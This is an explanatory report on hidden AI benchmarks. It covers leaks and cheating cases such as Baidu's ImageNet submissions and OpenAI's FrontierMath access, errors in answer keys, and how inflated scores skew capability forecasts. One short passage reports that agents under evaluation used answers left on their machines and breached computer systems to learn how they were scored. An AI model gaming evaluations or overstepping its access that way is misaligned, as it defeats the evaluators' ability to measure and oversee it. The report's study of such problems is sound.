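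The organisers held three unscored practice rounds but had no public leaderboard for teams to overfit. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that reliability and accuracy largely decided the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The final lasted about 143 hours and had seven phases, but Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Theori also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Without that penalty, it would have come second. Another team scored poorly on repairs because of a bug in the software that submitted them.

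To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools under ideal conditions. A standard fuzzer, which bombards software with varied inputs until it breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code repaired 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

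The final therefore understated what some systems could do when they worked. Those failures count against an agent when judging whether it can run unattended for six days, but not when judging whether AI can find a certain kind of flaw. Larger budgets would probably not have prevented the failures, because the seven teams spent only $359,000 of the $945,000 available.

### Agents in live Kaggle contests

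Kaggle's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest is another live competition between agents. Faisal describes a winner of an early milestone prize who added extra machinery to the organisers' template, but whose best run had all of that machinery switched off. The entrant also found that tests on the public games, which differ from the hidden ones by design, did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

People build the agents in these contests and decide what to submit. An agent could also do the entrant's job of analysing the data, training models and choosing the final entries. Most evidence on how well agents do this comes from benchmarks such as MLE-bench, which replay old contests, rather than from live contests.

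### Comparing the contests

The table shows the best result on each set of hidden tasks, which did not always belong to the overall winner.

| Contest | Hidden tasks | Relation to earlier or public tasks | Main limits | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, 2025 | 11 scenarios | Close variants | One fixed model | 7 of 11 |
| K Prize, round one, 2025 | Problems reported after the deadline | Same type, newer | Offline, limited computing | 7.5% |
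| AIMO 2, 2025 | 50 problems | Same format | Five hours on four L4 processors | 34 of 50 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | 63 planted flaws | New flaws modelled on old ones | $135,000 per team | 54 found by all teams together |
| First Proof, third batch, 2026 | 10 problems | Unpublished research | 24 hours per system | 9 of 10 |

Most of these tests are too small to distinguish agents with similar scores. A score of 7 out of 11 has a 95% Wilson interval of 35% to 85%, and a score of 34 out of 50 has an interval of 54% to 79%.

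Hidden tasks that are close variants of the public ones, like those in AssetOpsBench, can expose an agent tuned to particular wording, but they can't show whether it would handle different equipment.

A winning score can also be far below what AI could achieve on the same tasks if the strongest systems aren't entered. AssetOpsBench had only 11 fully ranked teams. Teams had to agree to release their systems to compete in the cyber final and accept prizes, and the K Prize reserved its $1 million for open-source work. A company has little reason to enter its most valuable model under such terms.

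## How hidden test sets have leaked or been gamed

A hidden test protects a ranking only as long as entrants can't get the answers. Some entrants have broken the rules to get them. In other cases, the organiser gave a company the tasks under a contract, or had to send them to the company to test its model.

### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of 100,000 test images on a server and let each team submit predictions twice a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48 submissions. More than 40 of the team's submissions came within five days. Baidu had recently reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly lower than Google's 4.82%.

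Luck from the extra submissions explains little of that lead. At Baidu's error rate, the standard error on 100,000 images is 0.066 percentage points. By chance, the best of 200 equally good, independent entries would score about 0.18 points better than its true accuracy, compared with 0.15 points for the best of 48. The team may have gained more by adjusting its system in response to the scores, but the published results can't show how much. The organisers barred Baidu from the server for a year, and the company apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

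### The PetFinder contest

In 2019 PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal adoption site, held a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would find a home. Entrants submitted programs and were not shown the private test cases, but the site had listed the same pets publicly, and the team that placed first had collected the answers for many of them. Its program identified those pets and looked up their outcomes in a seemingly unrelated data file. It corrected only about one prediction in ten to keep the score believable.

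Kaggle paid the prize without noticing the cheating. Benjamin Minixhofer, another contestant, discovered it months later while helping the site put the winning program to use. Without the stolen answers, the team would have finished around 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020.

This team could look up answers for both the public and private parts of the test set, so comparing its scores on the two would not have exposed it. Minixhofer could catch the team because the contest required code. A file of predictions would not have shown the lookup.

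### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate level to early research, and Tier 4, added later, has 50 research problems. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, many readers assumed that no AI company could see it. The contributing mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to email the problems.

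The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, released on 20 December 2024, acknowledged the company's support. That same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change and reported that many contributors had not known about the funding. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a planned holdout. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

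An Epoch employee replied on LessWrong that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A contributing mathematician asked how anybody could check. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could keep this promise and still benefit by testing many versions of a model on the problems and keeping whatever raised the score, a form of adaptive overfitting.

Epoch had not yet created the holdout when the dispute began. It planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but not their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, OpenAI ended up with all 300 statements in Tiers 1–3 and 247 of the solutions, as well as 30 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch shared neither the statements nor the solutions of the other 20 Tier 4 problems. Those 20 are a stricter test than the problems for which it withheld only the solutions, because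 a company that has a problem's statement can try to work out the solution.

o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap does not measure how much OpenAI benefited from access to the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and it may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

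### Whether access raised the scores

Comparing one model's results on accessible and held-out problems avoids those differences. Epoch AI has published both sets of results for three OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The table leaves out the public sample problems. Its last column uses Fisher's exact test to give the probability of a gap at least as unlikely as the one observed, if the model were equally likely to solve problems from either group.

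| Model and tier | Accessible to OpenAI | Held out | Difference (points) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved in either of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 | 22% |

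Only the last row suggests inflation. Its 95% interval runs from −4 to 24 points, so it is compatible with no benefit from access or a large one. If access caused the whole ten-point gap, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50% on Tiers 1–3 would be about eight points too high.

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, and a large benefit from access looks unlikely. But the three results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because related models attempted the same 48 problems. The held-out problems may also be easier, which would hide some inflation in the scores on the problems OpenAI had received.

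Scores from other companies' models could help settle this, because most developers have seen only the 12 public samples. Suppose a Google model scored 40 points lower on the 28 problems OpenAI can access than on the other 20, while an OpenAI model of similar strength scored 30 points lower. OpenAI's access could plausibly explain the difference of about ten points, but with so few problems, that estimate would also be very uncertain.

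### Why testing a commercial model exposes the tasks

When Epoch first tested GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI offered the model only through its web app, so Epoch's staff entered the problems there by hand. The 20 held-out Tier 4 problems therefore passed through OpenAI's computers and were only semi-private by the time GPT-5.2 Pro attempted them. There is no sign that OpenAI used them.

Any test of a commercial model exposes the questions to the company that runs it. Encryption protects a question in transit, but the company's system has to decrypt it for the model and may store it in a log. The organiser can keep the answers private, but the company's staff or a later model may be able to work them out. An agent test usually exposes more than the question, because the harness also sends the company the files the agent opens and the results of its actions.

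When a model is free to download, the organiser can choose whose computers run it. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks, an independent hosting service, to keep the problems away from the model's developer. Fireworks failed so often that Epoch retried only a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems. At a score near 50%, the smaller sample raises the standard error from about three percentage points to five.

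For closed models, organisers rely on contracts. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every company whose model it tests, so the company must not keep the tasks after the model has answered. ARC Prize cannot inspect the company's computers to check that it complies.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required retention of the data sent to the model. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The article presents the retention rule as one of Anthropic's protective policies. A company that keeps records to detect misuse will have trouble promising an evaluator that it won't retain the test questions.

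Epoch made a different choice and tested Fable 5 on FrontierMath's private problems that same month, though it may have had separate terms.

ARC Prize later resumed testing Anthropic's models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified semi-private scores for that model on 24 July, and the foundation had tested Claude Fable 5.2 by December. It is unclear whether Fable 5 itself was tested, though the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests it had an ARC-AGI-3 score by late July. If so, the score was no higher than 7.8%, the record before Opus 5. The later tests show that ARC Prize and Anthropic could agree on terms for other models, but they don't show which side conceded.

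Leaks can also come from the system being tested. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* audited runs in which agents used answers left on their own machines. In July 2026, agents under evaluation breached computer systems, apparently to learn how they were being scored, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR. Keeping a test set secret therefore now also depends on containing the agents being tested.

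### Errors that outsiders couldn't see

Hiding a test also hides its errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty at release and reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2%. Eight months later, after a review that used AI to flag suspect problems, Epoch had found errors in 42%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

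The faults had made current models look weaker than they were. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of problems, guessed that the share solved would level off below 70% even with repeated attempts, and concluded that about a fifth of the problems were probably too hard for the models. The audit later changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems (43%) in those tiers. Many of the problems that had looked too hard may have had wrong answers in the answer key.

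A perfect solver that failed every faulty problem would have scored only 57% on those tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was therefore much closer to the maximum than it appeared, unless models could often pass faulty problems anyway. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores for all models on the corrected version, with similar rankings. The old version therefore ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much of this mathematics they could do. Undetected errors probably distorted FrontierMath scores more than OpenAI's access did.

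The errors also weaken the comparison between accessible and held-out problems, because all the figures in the table come from the old version. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If most of these were among the 28 that OpenAI could see, they would explain part of the reversed gap.

Publishing the problems would probably have exposed the errors sooner, since any mathematician could have challenged an answer. But it would also have let every developer train on the problems. Publication doesn't guarantee a quick correction either, as the flaws in SWE-bench Verified show.

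According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Outside experts who could read the problems might have found more such shortcuts, or noticed that the set favoured certain fields or techniques.

### Ways to check a hidden test

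An organiser can check for wrong answers in the key by paying people to take the test. Chollet and colleagues report that two people attempted the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and solved every task between them. Both would probably have failed any task whose recorded answer was wrong. This method is cheap for puzzles that take 30 seconds, but a Tier 4 problem can take a specialist weeks. An AI review like Epoch's costs much less, but if it uses a commercial model, it has the same drawback as testing.

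Outsiders still have to trust the organiser's account of such checks. An independent custodian can help by holding the tasks and running the tests, provided it has no stake in the results. Epoch did this for the FrontierMath holdout, but its funding came from one of the companies it was testing. ARC Prize uses hidden tasks, recognises only scores from its own verification process, and is open about how that process works.

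*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) offers a way to audit hidden data without revealing it. The benchmark tests whether agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. Alongside its hidden part, it publishes a commitment that a third party can use for the audit. Such commitments are usually digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. A fingerprint can prove that the organiser did not swap tasks after seeing the results, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that was there from the start.

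Morla and colleagues also include a canary, a marker that a model should be able to reproduce only if it has been exposed to the benchmark's files. They measured how often their detection test raises a false alarm. Without that rate, an accusation of contamination is hard to assess.

Organisers can also publish a test set once they stop using it. Outsiders can then look for errors and rerun old systems, though any correction comes after people have relied on the scores. Publishing even a small sample is useful. In January 2026 Epoch corrected one of FrontierMath's public problems after several models had been giving the right answer to the question as worded. But an organiser that retires tasks has to replace them, and a commenter on LessWrong roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

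Tasks generated by a program are easier to replace, and outsiders can check the program if it is public, as the Power Systems Agent Benchmark's is. This approach works for fault currents and generator schedules, but no program can yet reliably produce original research problems with trustworthy answers.

Epoch AI has also started to publish unsolved problems, which don't need to be secret at first because there is no answer to leak. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a public set of 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026. Models get an offline collection of mathematics papers but no internet access. Epoch expects solutions to reach training data eventually and plans to monitor the effect.

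In a related collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it. *About FrontierMath* explains that later solutions would no longer be discoveries, so the collection gives no percentage scores. Some of the problems probably have no solution of the kind Epoch can check, so a model's failure on one of them is weak evidence about its ability.

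## What this means for forecasts of AI capability

Inflated scores may throw off a forecast that extends a trend over several years by only a few months, but they can lead a forecaster comparing two companies to badly misjudge the size of the lead.

### How forecasters use benchmark scores

One common forecasting method extends a trend until it reaches a threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has done this with time horizons measured by METR. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after he lowered his estimates of how long horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4, and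 of the horizon such an AI would need, from three years to one.

A single benchmark can't support a long trend, because models eventually score close to 100%. Forecasters therefore also merge many benchmarks into one scale. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains. As the analyst scaling01 explained in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the index gives each model a capability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a:

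expected score = σ(a(θ − d))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability exceeds difficulty. Fitting all the values at once makes it possible to place models on the same scale even if they haven't taken all the same tests.

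Forecasters also use such scales to compare developers. They usually express the difference as a lag, the time since the leading developer's models were as capable as the follower's are now.

### Capability plus inflation

The best score at time t has two parts:

S(t) = C(t) + b(t)

C(t) is capability, the score the model would get on new tasks of the same kinds, and b(t) is inflation. If capability rises by g points a year and inflation stays constant at b, the score reaches every threshold b/g years before capability does. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 3 points of inflation would make the score reach a threshold 3/14 of a year, or about 2.6 months, too early. Constant inflation would not change the slope or the estimated time between any two thresholds.

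Growing inflation makes the slope too steep as well. Suppose the score rises by 14 points a year, but 2 of those points are new inflation, and the current score is 3 points too high. If a threshold is 28 points above the current score, a forecaster will expect the score to reach it in two years. But actual capability is 31 points below the threshold and rises by 12 points a year, so it will take almost 2.6 years, and the forecast is seven months too early. For a threshold 56 points away, the forecast would be 11 months too early. If organisers replace leaked benchmarks with hidden ones, inflation can shrink, which makes progress look slower than it is.

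Score inflation cancels out when it is the same for every model. If a forecaster sets a threshold at the score of a model that could already do a certain job, and that score was 3 points too high, later models whose scores are also 3 points too high will still reach the threshold on the right date. Similarly, the ECI's formula uses a(θ − d), where θ is a model's capability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. If leaked answers add the same amount k to this term for every model, the result is identical to lowering d by k/a. The benchmark's estimated difficulty then falls, but the capability estimates don't change unless inflation differs between models.

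Inflation is also often a smaller source of error than the forecaster's other assumptions. If leaked tasks made METR's time horizons 20% too long, the forecast date would shift by log₂(1.2) doublings, or about one month if horizons double every four months. At the same rate, Kokotajlo's change from a three-year threshold to a one-year threshold shifts the date by about six months. Going from a horizon of three hours to one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 9.4 doublings, so a doubling time of 5.5 months instead of 4 delays the date by 14 months. These figures assume steady exponential growth, which many forecasters doubt.

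### Why comparisons between developers are more fragile

When a forecaster compares two developers, only the difference in their score inflation distorts the estimated lead. Suppose one company's model is really nine ECI points more capable than another's, a lead of 7.7 months at 14 points a year. If the weaker model's score is inflated by three points more, the lead appears to be six points, or 5.1 months. Because leads are short, the same 2.6-month error as before removes a third of this one, whereas it would be only 7% of a three-year forecast.

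The most direct evidence on this comes from open models, which anyone can download. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a LessWrong analysis by a team that runs one of the private benchmarks included, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Open models were recently about 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

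The midpoints differ by four months, which corresponds to 4.7 ECI points at 14 points a year. If inflation caused the whole difference, open models' public scores would be that much more inflated than closed models' scores. But several other things could make the private lag look too long:

- For private tests, organisers often run open models on independent hosting services, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. In The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI names the choice of provider as the cause of the widest swings in results.
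- OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize's semi-private tasks had passed through closed developers' computers. Any benefit would have gone to closed models.
- The private benchmarks covered different skills. All three in the reasoning category, where the lag was longest, were private.

Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a threshold early by luck and could lengthen the lag on both kinds of benchmark. The team also relied partly on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which comparisons to accept, but published the reasons.

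### What the US government's tests of DeepSeek show

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them held out. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, but interpreted DeepSeek's own results as implying a lag of only about two months. The table gives scores on five of the nine benchmarks.

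| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | No | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Yes | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes, semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |

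DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. The larger gap on PortBench is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's public coding score was inflated than it looks, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scored almost the same as DeepSeek on both tests, so its public score would have to be about equally inflated. A simpler explanation is that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates strong models well, partly because of its faulty tasks. DeepSeek was also far behind on the hacking benchmark, which was not held out, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks.

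DeepSeek itself probably believed the lag was longer than two months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company's technical paper put it at 3 to 6 months. False reporting doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI found only small differences between several developers' figures for that test and its own, such as 71.1% and 70.7% for Qwen 3. The main difference was the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its set in advance.

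CAISI's choice of tests can still favour one side. CAISI is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. Developers can also raise their hidden ARC-AGI-2 scores by practising on similar puzzles, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues. A developer that practised less would look further behind on that test than it is on ordinary work.

### Other estimates of the lag

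Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The ECI combines public and private benchmarks. Epoch's Barry used a cybersecurity version of the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the choice of index. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a lag of about 1.5 months on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to agent and short coding tasks, while the ECI includes FrontierMath, on which Kimi did poorly. Kimi's preliminary ECI score also had a 90% interval more than four points wide. At 14 points a year, that is almost four months, nearly as long as the estimated ECI lag.

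Kimi also did badly on a public test. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. Another cybersecurity test suggests that Kimi is catching up faster. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models first solved tasks on CyScenarioBench in early 2026, and that Kimi did so within months.

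Lags also change quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. Together, these estimates support adding a few months to a lag based only on public benchmarks, but they don't show how much of that addition corrects for inflated scores rather than reflecting tests of different skills.

All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forecaster may want to know when the follower will match today's leader, which will take longer than the lag if the leader is improving faster than the follower. Using ECI trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models were 6.1 months behind but would need 11 months from the release of Claude Mythos Preview to match it. If inflation is growing faster in the followers' scores than in the leader's, the real wait is even longer.

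### Should forecasters expect less than the trend?

Lowering recent forecasts because benchmark scores might be inflated would have made them less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but the two described here were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

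Part of the rise on FrontierMath came from a change in the test. Faulty problems had limited scores on the old version to about 57%, so the 94% score almost certainly refers to the corrected version. But the 40% score came before the correction and exceeded Todd's forecast a year early. OpenAI's access may also have inflated scores, but probably by far less than the 62 points by which Todd's forecast was too low.

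A forecaster who predicts a published score should include the inflation in it, because the forecast will be judged against that score. Subtracting the inflation makes sense only if the question is about capability.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had assumed a rate of progress about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued. He had also thought of progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On the logistic curve behind the ECI, equal gains in capability multiply low scores by about the same factor.

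The strongest evidence that the mathematical progress was real comes from unsolved problems, because they had no answers that could have leaked. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and making new discoveries, and had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

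More aggressive forecasts erred the other way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Because forecasts have missed in both directions, the record doesn't support adding a fixed amount to every one, and it suggests that a forecaster worried about inflated scores should correct for them explicitly, in points or months, rather than assume that the whole trend is an illusion.

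### From scores to useful work

A correct forecast of a score can still lead to a wrong forecast of what AI will do at work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to fix problems in their own open-source projects when they could use AI tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they used, had scored over 60% on SWE-bench Verified. METR then had the same model attempt 18 tasks from projects like these. It passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Some lacked documentation or adequate tests, which the scorer didn't check. A hidden set of similar tasks with the same scorer would have given the same misleading result.

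Those models are now old, and AI has become much more useful since. But Todd's review suggests that forecasts of economic effects were more accurate than forecasts of scores. Most forecasters on the panel he joined expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that large effects on GDP and employment would not have appeared yet. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

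The AI Futures Project has moved away from benchmark thresholds for a related reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and also tried extrapolating revenue.

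In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave most weight in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

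Measuring the work directly avoids contamination and faulty benchmark scorers, but it has its own errors. If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the 1.7, METR's range corresponds to an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Some of the project's other methods use workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and Lifland and colleagues accept that such self-reports may be too optimistic. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

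Their analysis also shows why a steady rise on an index can be a poor guide to usefulness. To match the measured speed-up, each ECI point must recently have multiplied AI's contribution to research by more than the previous point did. If that pattern continues, the same milestone would be reached in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. A forecaster who assumed that each point had the same effect would have expected much less change from the same scores.

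### Writing a forecasting question for a hidden test

"Will AI reach 80% on a hidden coding test by the end of 2027?" is a poor forecasting question, because the result could depend on details it leaves open. A better version might specify the following:

- The question counts the average of five runs by the best model on general sale on 1 December 2027.
- The organiser uses a named version of its harness, a stated reasoning setting and host, and at most $5 of computing per task.
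- The test has 500 tasks, drawn at random from a larger pool that the organiser has described.
- A named custodian holds the tasks and publishes a list of everyone who has received them.
- If the organiser corrects, replaces or retires tasks, the original set and answer key still count. If the answers leak, only models trained before the leak count.

The harness and reasoning setting can matter more than a year of progress. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the provider adapter, it scored above 98% at both. A forecasting question can't account for these differences with a spending limit alone, because the medium run cost $48,090 and the better maximum run cost only $26,098. A question about a contest should also name the models its rules exclude, since limits on entries can keep the score far below what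 commercial systems could achieve.

A threshold question is more likely to resolve "yes" by luck when there are fewer tasks. A model with a true success rate of 75% has about a 12% chance of scoring at least 80% on 120 tasks, but less than a 1% chance on 500. Lucky results are also more likely if the question counts the best score of many models, so the organiser could retest the leader on a second hidden set.

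Forecasters can better judge how much score inflation to expect when they are told who holds the test questions and answers. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that organisers keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They warn that an organiser that also sells services to the companies it tests has a conflict of interest.

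The rule for retired sets would have mattered for FrontierMath. A 2025 question asking when models would pass 60% could have had resolution dates months apart, depending on whether corrected answers counted. Keeping the original answer key makes the outcome predictable but preserves the key's mistakes. To continue the trend on a new set, an organiser can run several older models on both sets and use the differences in their scores to put all results on one scale.

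Truong and colleagues model this approach on the SAT, the American college admission test. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but checks how well scores predict students' later grades. AI forecasters could do something similar by pairing each forecasting question about a hidden test with one about practical work. For a coding benchmark, the second question might be what share of the same agent's changes project maintainers will accept without further edits. If the score rises much faster than the acceptance rate, forecasters will know not to treat the two as interchangeable.
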